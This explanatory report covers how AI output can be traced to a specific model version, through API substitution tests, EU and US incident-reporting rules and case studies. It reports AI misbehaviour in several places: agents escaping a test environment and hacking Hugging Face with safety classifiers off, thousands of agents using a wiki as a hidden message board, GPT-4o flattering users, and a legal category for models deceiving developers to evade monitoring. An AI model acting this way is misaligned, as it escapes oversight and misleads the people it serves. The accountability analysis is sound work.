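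Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early method of this kind. They took 25 short passages from Wikipedia and asked the API and a reference copy of the model to continue them, collecting about ten answers of up to 50 tokens per passage from each. The test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If answers from the API resemble each other, and reference answers resemble each other, more than the two groups resemble one another, the models probably differ. In symbols, the distance between the API's answers, Q, and the reference answers, P, is

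D = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)],

where k is the number of matching positions, p and p′ are reference answers, and q and q′ are answers from the API.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantised and watermarked models. It almost always detected a swap between model families, but in a harder version that compared characters, it detected Llama-3 8B served in place of Llama-3.1 8B only 76% of the time. It also had more than a 50% chance of detecting a Llama model that the researchers had trained for 42 further steps. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

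Cai and colleagues showed how a provider could evade such tests. When only a fifth of the answers came from a quantised model, the equality test detected the substitution no more often than it raised false alarms. Other methods did worse still. Classifiers trained on 10,000 answers from each version could tell a quantised model from the original only about half the time, as often as guessing would. Asking a model for its name usually revealed only its family, and a system prompt could make it give a false name. Comparing greedy answers token by token found differences even where the model was supposed to be the same. Across 100 queries, no API matched the researchers' own copy exactly.

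*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the equality test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The test flagged one service's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 as different from the official versions on two sets of questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the samples examined.

Honest providers cause trouble too, because they choose different temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026), published in October, is designed to ignore these differences. It sends 200 requests and scores each answer by how surprising the claimed model finds it:

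z = Σₜ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜσₜ²),

where sₜ is the surprise at token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the surprise the model would expect on average, and σₜ² is the variance. A provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first picks the temperature that centres them on zero. It then counts answers with a score above 3, which are more likely to come from another model. The alarm threshold comes from running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

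On 26 apparently honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, API-TAIL had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. Replacing Qwen3.8-27B with the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, was the hardest case:

| Where the older release ran | Power with short answers | Power with longer answers and default settings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outside provider | 33% | 69% |
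| Developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

Doubling the number of requests raised three of these figures to between 62% and 93%, but the last stayed at zero. If a provider passes this test, the customer can be fairly confident that it isn't mixing in a model from another family, but it could still be mixing in the previous version. The customer also needs the claimed model's weights, so they can't test closed models this way.

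### Detecting small changes between versions

Tests that compare an API's current responses with its earlier ones can be far more sensitive, and they work on closed models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token and record the log-probabilities that the API returns for the most likely tokens. The log-probabilities vary a little between requests, so the test compares averages over ten or more requests before and after a suspected change.

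The researchers made 290 altered copies of five open models by training them further, adding noise or removing weights. Their test had an AUC of 0.915, against 0.670 for Model Equality Testing, and it could detect a single step of ordinary training. Changes made with small adapters were much harder to detect, because one step of adapter training moved the weights about 3,000 times less. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

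The team monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details. But only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities. A provider can also block such cheap checks by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

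*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without log-probabilities. It uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two tokens. At temperature zero, small rounding differences make the model alternate between them, and a tiny change in the weights can make it settle on one. To find such prompts, the researchers send many random ones three times each and keep those that get more than one answer.

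They then sample each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference, and later send five prompts three times each to check for changes. One prompt would not be enough, because an unchanged model that alternates evenly between two tokens gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. If the prompts are independent, the chance that all five do so is about 0.1%. The method had an AUC of 0.87 for detecting the change made by a single training step. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes on 8 of 53 live endpoints. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a completely different one.

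These two tests come closest to telling neighbouring checkpoints apart, but like OpenAI's old system_fingerprint field, they show only that something changed. New serving software could trigger them as easily as new weights. An operator or auditor with access to archived checkpoints could try to identify the live one by recording each checkpoint's probabilities for the same prompts and comparing them with the live API's to find the closest match. The 2025 study notes that researchers can often turn a change detector into an identification method this way. But its experiments compared altered models with the original, which is easier than picking the right one from a series of checkpoints released a few hours apart. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test neighbouring checkpoints either. For a product that changes this often, a digest reported by the server is much better evidence than any of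 these tests.

### What each method can prove

| Method | What it can show | Who can rely on it | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain or Merkle tree | Nobody changed the record after an outsider received the last hash or root | Anyone who trusts that outsider's copy | The record, and the later records or a Merkle proof |
| Signature | The operator issued this record or root | Anyone | The operator's public key |
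| Outside timestamp | The record existed by a certain time | Anyone who trusts the timestamping service | The signed root and a proof |
| Hardware attestation | A server loaded certain weights and software | Anyone who trusts the chip maker | The signed report and the expected hashes |
| Exact replay | The recorded configuration gives the same answer | The operator, or an auditor with access | Weights, input, seed and serving software that ignores batch size |
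| Token-DiFR | The recorded words fit the claimed weights and sampling settings | Anyone who can run the model | Weights, full text, seed and sampling code |
| TOPLOC | The claimed model processed the recorded text | Anyone who can run the model | Weights, full text and the values saved during generation |
| Model Equality Testing | The API's current answers differ from a reference | The customer who ran the test | About 250 answers each from the API and the reference |
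| *API-TAIL* | Another model probably writes some of the API's current answers | The customer who ran the test | 200 answers and the claimed model's weights |
| Log-probability tracking | The API has changed since an earlier test | The customer who ran the tests | Regular requests and log-probabilities |
| Near-tied prompts | The API has changed since an earlier test | The customer who ran the tests | Regular requests at very low temperature |

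## What AI laws and reporting rules require

None of the main EU and US rules on AI incidents expressly requires a company to record which model version produced each output. But some require reports that a company could hardly complete without that record.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules. Its logging duties apply to high-risk systems, which are either stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency dispatch, or parts of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. The Act defines a provider as a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

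If the medicines assistant is a general chat product, it is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act's incident rules for high-risk systems wouldn't apply even if its advice put the user in hospital. If it is a medical device, its provider reports injuries under the EU's medical device rules, and under the AI Act has to report only infringements of fundamental rights.

### What high-risk systems must log

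Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must make each system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. They must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that providers and deployers need to monitor the system in use.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention recording which model version produced each output. It sets minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

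During a canary release, the old and new versions run at the same time, so release times can't identify which one produced an output. A provider that releases versions gradually would therefore struggle to show that its system is traceable unless it records the version with each output. It could still argue that logging each release as an event is enough, and no court seems to have decided the point.

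The technical documentation that the Act requires must include the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones, the versions of relevant software and firmware, and the changes the provider makes over the system's lifetime. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. It is close to a release register, but the Act doesn't require a link from each output to an entry in it.

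Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty. Keeping full version rows for six months, as in the tiered schedule above, would meet the minimum exactly. Deleting content after 30 days could break the rule if the event logs include inputs or outputs.

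Both duties cover only the logs that a company controls. Suppose a start-up builds a hiring tool on another company's model, which it uses through an API. The start-up is the provider of the high-risk system, but the model's developer holds the server logs that show which weights and serving build produced each output. Article 19 doesn't require the developer to keep those logs, because the developer is only a supplier.

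The start-up therefore has to get this information by contract. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The agreement could require a configuration identifier with every response and set a minimum retention period for the matching register entry.

National authorities can demand the logs from a provider if they give reasons, but only as far as the provider controls them. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, takes the national authority's place for some systems, including most of those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Under the amended Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office can inspect a company's premises, copy its records and demand explanations of its systems. It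 can also order the company to retain any data it considers necessary for checking compliance. Such an order would preserve existing version records but couldn't recover a version the company never recorded.

### When the duties begin

The AI Act's logging duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028, to those in regulated products. The regulation didn't change the wording of Articles 12, 19, 26(6) or 73.

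Providers probably don't have to file serious incident reports under Article 73 until the new dates. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter, so on paper it has applied since August 2, 2026. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among the postponed sections. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, also counted incident reporting among the delayed duties when it described the provisional agreement on the amendment.

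A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. According to the European Union's explanation, the exemption also covers further units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. If a provider often retrains a product or changes its prompts, the release register would be the main evidence that the exemption still holds. The regulation sets no threshold for how much retraining counts as a significant change.

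Standards could fill in the details that Article 12 leaves out. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. By May 2026, three drafts, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, had reached public consultation, and most of the others were still in preparation, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). The standard closest to version records is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. It was still a draft in 2025 and, like the Act, deals with logging events. For now, providers have to choose which fields to record.

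### Reporting a serious incident

An incident is serious under the Act if a system's malfunction directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report the incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives the maximum time as 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if somebody died, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" that affects people in several member states. The provider can send an incomplete report first.

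The causal link that matters for reporting is between the harm and the AI system as a whole. If version A has always given a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 times, the provider has to report a serious injury from that answer even though no release made the answer more likely. The provider needs to know the version later, when it has to explain the cause and show that its remedy works.

Deployers must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. A deployer with no version information in its own logs would then have to report on a system whose configuration it doesn't know.

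Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The European Commission's draft lists software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files among the alterations to consider. A rollback is a configuration change, so an operator that withdraws a faulty version could remove evidence. Saving the checkpoint, the register entry and the affected rows before the rollback would largely prevent this. The restriction applies to investigations, so an urgent rollback to protect people may fall outside it, but the draft doesn't address this.

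Routine releases can also replace the checkpoint at fault, which could be gone before an authority opens the report unless the provider archives its checkpoints. A system that gets a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor's Composer did in early 2026, would go through 72 releases in a 15-day reporting period.

The European Commission published a draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, with the guidance in September 2025. The form has fields for the software version and the firmware version, but no separate field for weights, prompts, sampling settings or the serving build. Its "Model" field appears beside the catalogue, serial and batch numbers, so it seems to refer to a product model, as with a machine.

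The form also suits incidents involving several systems poorly. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the drafts assume a single system and a single failure. The clinic's lost scans would be difficult to report even though only one agent was involved, because three versions contributed to the deletion and the form has room for only one version.

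Comments on the drafts closed on November 7, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2, 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*), but the Commission doesn't appear to have finalized either document by early December. Spain's AI supervisor has published its own guide to reporting serious incidents, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*.

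### One incident on the EU form

Suppose a company sells German employers a tool that screens job applications. On March 6, 2028, it moves a random 20% of applications to version B, which has a new system prompt. On March 15 an employer complains that the tool is rejecting too many women, and the company rolls B back the next morning after archiving it and informing the authority. By then the tool has screened 50,000 applications, half of them from women:

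| Version | Women screened | Women passed | Men screened | Men passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 20,000 | 6,000 (30%) | 20,000 | 6,000 (30%) |
| B | 5,000 | 900 (18%) | 5,000 | 1,500 (30%) |
| **Both** | **25,000** | **6,900 (27.6%)** | **25,000** | **7,500 (30%)** |

The draft guidance gives a hiring system that excludes candidates by gender as an example of a reportable infringement, provided that it happens on a large scale. The company would have until March 30 to report. These are some of the form's main fields:

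| Field on the form | Answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the incident | March 6–16, 2028 | Version rows: B's first and last outputs |
| Date and time of detection | March 15, 09:30 | Complaint log |
| Classification | Infringement of fundamental rights obligations | Legal assessment |
| Registration ID and system name | As registered | Company files |
| Software version | Version B | Version rows and release register |
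| What went wrong, effects and likely cause | B passed 18% of women, A passed 30% | Version rows combined with screening results |
| Estimated number of users affected | 5,000 women screened by B | Exposure count |
| Remedial actions | Rollback on March 16 | Release register, checked against the servers' digests |
| Possible root causes | New system prompt | Register comparison, confirmed by re-running applications |

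Without version records, the company could still fill in the detection date, the classification and its own details. For everything else, it would have only the bottom row of the first table, where the gap is 2.4 percentage points instead of 12. Any of the 25,000 women might have been affected. With the records, the company can narrow this to 5,000 women and estimate that about 600 of them would have passed under version A.

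The number of "users" could mean the employers who use the tool directly or the applicants who are harmed, so the company should give both figures. It should also put the configuration identifier and the changed prompt in the free-text description, since neither has its own field. An exposure count by country would also be useful. If the company had tested version B across the EU, the case might have been a widespread infringement, with a deadline of two days instead of 15.

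### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones. Article 55 requires their developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but developers of models on the market by then have until August 2, 2027, to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

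The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and other developers signed in 2025, explains how to meet the duty. Under Commitment 9 of its safety chapter, the first report must give the dates of the incident, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the available material on the model's role, and the developer's response. It is due within these periods after the developer learns of its model's involvement:

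- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The full report must include a root cause analysis describing the outputs that led to the harm and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguard failures. The developer keeps the documentation for at least five years. On November 4, 2025, the Commission published a form whose fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

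These rules come closer than the high-risk form to requiring developers to report a configuration. A developer could meet the requirement to name "the model involved" with a product name, but it can hardly explain what led to an output without knowing the prompt, settings, tools and filters. It also needs the text, which it may have deleted before learning of the incident. The Code requires the developer to state in the report which information is missing.

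The deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, so a company with poor records may find out later and have more time to report. The duty to look for incidents only partly makes up for this.

The Code also covers near misses, which the Act does not mention. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that near misses can oblige a developer to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. A developer that logs only harmful cases could not tell whether near misses had become more common with a particular version.

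On September 7, 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about a German wiki. Thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems had used the site as a message board between May 11 and July 2. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that independent researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. An operator that discovered the activity on September 7 and had kept content for only 30 days after each output would have lost all of that content. Recording only a model name would also reveal little about the 3,103 agents, which might have had different prompts, tools and checkpoints.

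It is unclear whether OpenAI had to file the report. Hennis thinks the incident does not easily fit the Act's definition, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. He notes that the Code describes reporting as "not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it easier for companies to report doubtful cases. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* says that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, and that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be.

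Commentators also disagree about whether the Act covers models still in testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. By October, the Commission was investigating incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

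The Hugging Face case also shows why internal tests need version records. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and the researchers had turned off the safety classifiers that block risky cyber activity in the public product. A report that named only GPT-5.6 Sol would have described a safer configuration than the one the researchers used.

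### Incident reports in the United States

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report "critical safety incidents". Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the Hugging Face hack meets all these conditions. An injury to one person from bad advice about medicines would almost certainly not qualify.

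California requires incident reports to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. New York's requirements are similar. Neither state expressly requires the model version, the prompt or the number of people affected.

Federal law had no equivalent duty when members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). To shut down only one version, an operator would need to know which servers were running it.

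| Rules | Who reports | First report due | Version details required | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73, with the draft form | Providers of high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Software and firmware version | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |
| Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Signatories with systemic-risk models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Model involved, then outputs, inputs and safeguard failures | August 2025 for the underlying duty |
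| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | None | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | None | January 2027 |

### Whether the forms should require more

Arnold and Llerena want reports to contain enough detail for authorities to act on. Their questions about the Hugging Face hack include which prompts and incentives the models had, and how their safeguards differed from those of public models. A good version record would contain much of this information. Arnold and Llerena would also let authorities demand further details after an incident, because nobody can predict every question.

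The main worry about heavier reporting duties is that they could make companies less willing to report. UVA Darden quotes a warning that badly designed rules might discourage voluntary disclosure and leave government and industry less informed. Companies also have reason to keep prompts and model details secret, and engineers handling an emergency have little time for long forms.

A report field for the configuration identifier, which is a hash of the component list, would avoid most of these problems. A company with version records could fill it in within minutes. The hash wouldn't reveal the prompt or the weights, but if the authority later requested the list, it could recompute the hash and check that the company hadn't substituted another configuration after filing the report.

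## How investigators and courts have used version records

### Crash reports

Crash investigators have asked for software versions for several years. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. Its current rules, in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. They cover automated driving systems, which can do all the driving, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver stays attentive.

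A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The company must report within five days if, for example, somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems monthly. Failing to report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

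The form has a field for the "automation feature version", which the current order describes as a name, "such as a trade name or other designator". One trade name can cover many software releases, as "GPT-4o" did, so a company might be able to fill in the field without identifying the software that was driving. For the previous form, NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions* lists separate fields for the versions of the system, its hardware and its software at the time of the incident.

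Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the version confidential. The agency still receives it, but the version is redacted in the public data while the confidentiality claim is pending or if the agency accepts the claim. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) supports the reporting programme but objects that companies can redact potentially critical details. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Collision Reporting Template*, revised in December 2025, also has a version field and a flag for marking it confidential.

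Even complete version data would not let outsiders calculate a crash rate. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. The crash counts also depend on which crashes companies learn about. A robotaxi operator usually learns of a crash at once from the vehicle's data, while the maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may learn of it only if the owner gets in touch.

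The reports have nevertheless led to action. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems from June to December 2025. By July 2026, the agency's contacts with companies under the order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. NHTSA doesn't say how often the version field mattered. It is drafting a rule to add the reporting duties to its regulations.

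### Recalling a software version

In May 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because they could run into chains, gates and similar barriers. The recall covered Waymo's fifth-generation driving system with software released before November 7, 2024. The software version determined which vehicles were affected, whereas car makers often define a recall by model year or factory. Waymo had already updated the fleet before it announced the recall, so no vehicle had to go to a workshop.

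The software version showed which vehicles had the fault and, with the update logs, when each was fixed. To find out whether the newer software would have avoided a particular collision, engineers would still have to run the recorded sensor data through both versions, much as an AI operator replays a request.

Some countries also require the vehicle itself to store the version. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver. It requires each car to have a data storage system that can show how the lane-keeping system and the driver interacted. It also defines a software identification number, which the manufacturer chooses to represent the software relevant to the vehicle's approval.

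Paragraph 8 of the regulation requires the car to store the time and type of events such as switching the system on, asking the driver to take over and detecting a collision. For each event, an investigator must be able to identify the software present at the time. The resulting record is close to a version row, and it shows whether the person or the software was driving, which often decides who was at fault. But the identification number covers only software that matters for approval, so two cars with the same number could differ in other software.

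A car is easier to trace than an AI response. It has a serial number and runs one release of its driving software at a time, so a regulator can list the affected vehicles and check one in a garage. A chatbot user has no comparable object to examine, and her next question may go to a different server. Waymo's recall also removed the fault from each car that received the update, but withdrawing a chatbot version doesn't correct advice that people have already read.

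### Orders from trading algorithms

Financial supervisors in the European Union can trace an order to the algorithm that placed it. Since January 2018, the MiFID II directive on financial markets and its companion regulation, MiFIR, have required investment firms to identify by code the person or algorithm responsible for each investment decision and for its execution. These codes go into the order records that trading venues keep for five years and into the transaction reports that firms send to supervisors.

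The firm chooses each algorithm's identification code. Under the detailed rules, this code must be unique to a set of computer code or a trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently and never reuse it for another algorithm. The firm must also record each material change to its trading software, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. The algorithm codes and the change log work much like configuration identifiers and a release register.

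Suppose a share price falls 4% in two minutes, and one firm sent 12,000 orders in that time. A supervisor can group these orders by algorithm code. If algorithm X placed and cancelled 9,000 buy orders while algorithm Y sold shares, the pattern may be spoofing, which means placing orders without intending to fill them, so as to move the price. The supervisor can then ask the firm to describe both strategies, their trading limits and the tests they passed.

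The codes identify which algorithms sent the orders, but the supervisor may also need the change log, the source code and the staff's messages to determine whether the firm meant to deceive other traders or had a programming error. The codes also don't always identify a version, because a firm that assigns one code to a whole strategy could revise the program and keep the same code. The rules refer to software code and strategies, so it is unclear whether retraining a model's weights creates a new algorithm.

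Trading venues keep their own copy of every order, so a firm that altered its records would have to explain why they no longer matched the venue's. Most AI services lack this safeguard, because a chatbot's operator often holds the only full record and the user has at most a copy of the conversation. Orders are also easier to search for signs of harm. A program can compare prices, quantities and cancellation times across millions of orders, but finding dangerous advice about medicines requires reading the conversations.

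### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's flattery of users in April 2025 to one update, partly by the update's timing. By April 27, two days after the update's release, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. The next day it began rolling back the update, which took about 24 hours.

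A user who saved a flattering answer on April 28 could therefore have received it from the new weights with the revised prompt or, less probably, from the old weights. Willison published a comparison of the system prompts before and after the change, so outsiders could see how the instructions differed, but they couldn't examine the withdrawn weights because OpenAI did not release them.

The flattery subsided after the rollback, which is good evidence that the update caused it. But the prompt had changed a day earlier, so the rollback alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from restoring the weights. It also doesn't show which part of the update was to blame, because OpenAI had combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the cause was not obvious even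 to OpenAI. The company suspected that the changes had caused the problem in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own. It also thought that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

The rollback compared only a model with all of the update's changes and a model with none of them. To separate the effects of the changes, OpenAI would have had to train models with some of them and test those models for flattery. A version record can identify which update produced an answer, but choosing which models to train also requires a log of the training changes.

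Waymo could define its recall by a software release because it was looking for a specific failure, a vehicle hitting a barrier. Flattery is a matter of degree, and the earlier GPT-4o flattered people too, so a single fawning answer would not have shown which version wrote it.

### Grok's prompts in May and July 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review.

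Outsiders could check part of this account. The replies were public and timestamped, so anyone could see when the topic started to appear and when it stopped. The sudden change and narrow subject also fit an edited prompt better than a change in training. But outsiders could not see the edited prompt or the log of who had changed it, and xAI did not name the person. A trading firm in the EU would have to record who made and who approved a material change like this one.

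On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI was publishing Grok's prompts by then, and readers noticed a recently added line telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. xAI removed it that day, and many people assumed the line had caused the posts.

xAI's explanation, published on July 12, was different. It blamed an update to code that prepared Grok's input before the model ran, and said that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". The update had been live for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post that Grok was answering. When that post was extremist, Grok tended to answer in kind. xAI said it had found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions.

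Outsiders had found a plausible cause in the published prompt, but xAI's account did not support it. They couldn't check which explanation was right, because a file on GitHub doesn't show what text the servers assembled for a particular reply. If each reply had carried a hash of its complete instructions, the hash would have changed when the update went live, and anyone could have compared it with a hash of the published file. The model's name would not have helped, since xAI said the fault lay outside the model. Testing Grok afterwards was also unreliable, because xAI introduced Grok 4 on July 9 and the same question might soon have reached different weights.

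### Two lawsuits against OpenAI

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that GPT-4o was defectively designed. Their complaint quotes conversations found on his phone and alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

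The complaint names GPT-4o, but that doesn't identify a version. According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024, and he died on April 11, 2025. OpenAI's release notes list updates to GPT-4o in November, January and March, so his conversations could have involved at least four versions. The April 25 update, which made the model more flattering, was released after his death. But OpenAI had tested it on some users beforehand, and only a record of which test groups his account was in could rule out that he received it.

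In an amended complaint from October 2025, which depends more heavily on versions, the family alleges that OpenAI weakened its guidance on conversations about self-harm in May 2024 and again in February 2025. They say Adam's use of ChatGPT rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 in April, and the share of messages with self-harm content rose from 1.6% to 17%.

These figures can't separate a change in ChatGPT from a change in Adam's state, since both could have happened in the same months. The date of new guidance also doesn't show when he began receiving answers from a model trained on it, though a release register could supply that date. Running his earlier messages on archived versions from before and after the change would be stronger evidence, because both versions would receive the same messages. Even if their answers clearly differed, the court would still have to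 decide whether the answers Adam received contributed to his death, which depends on much more than the software.

In a second case, the lawyers had far less text to work with. The estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself that August. The son had posted videos of some of his conversations with ChatGPT, but the complaint alleges that OpenAI declined to give the estate the full history. Without it, the estate can't tell whether the clips are typical of what he read, even if it knows which model version produced each one.

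A court can order a company to hand over logs, as one did in OpenAI's copyright case. For claims about how months of conversation affected a person, a useful request covers the version rows and register entries as well as the conversations. The comparison with vehicles is weak here, because a crash takes seconds and leaves physical evidence.

### What investigators of AI agents should receive

Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, give investigators more to reconstruct than chatbots do. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) finds that no standard exists for reporting security incidents involving agents. A full description of an agent may need to include its memory state, its permissions, the versions of its tools, its messages to other agents and the intermediate states of its sub-agents.

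Ezell and colleagues propose dividing such information between the incident report and the developer's own archive. The report would include the exact version of the model and of the system around it, the version of each tool, and harmless settings such as temperature and seed. They say investigators need the exact version to reconstruct an incident and can also use it to group incidents that came from the same system.

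The developer would keep the more sensitive material and share it with investigators on request:

- **Activity logs:** the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning, with times and component identifiers
- **Change logs:** for each new version, the training data, feedback and learning methods behind the update, and any changes to the harness
- **Tool records:** what the agent tried to do with each tool, what came back, and the tool's state before and after

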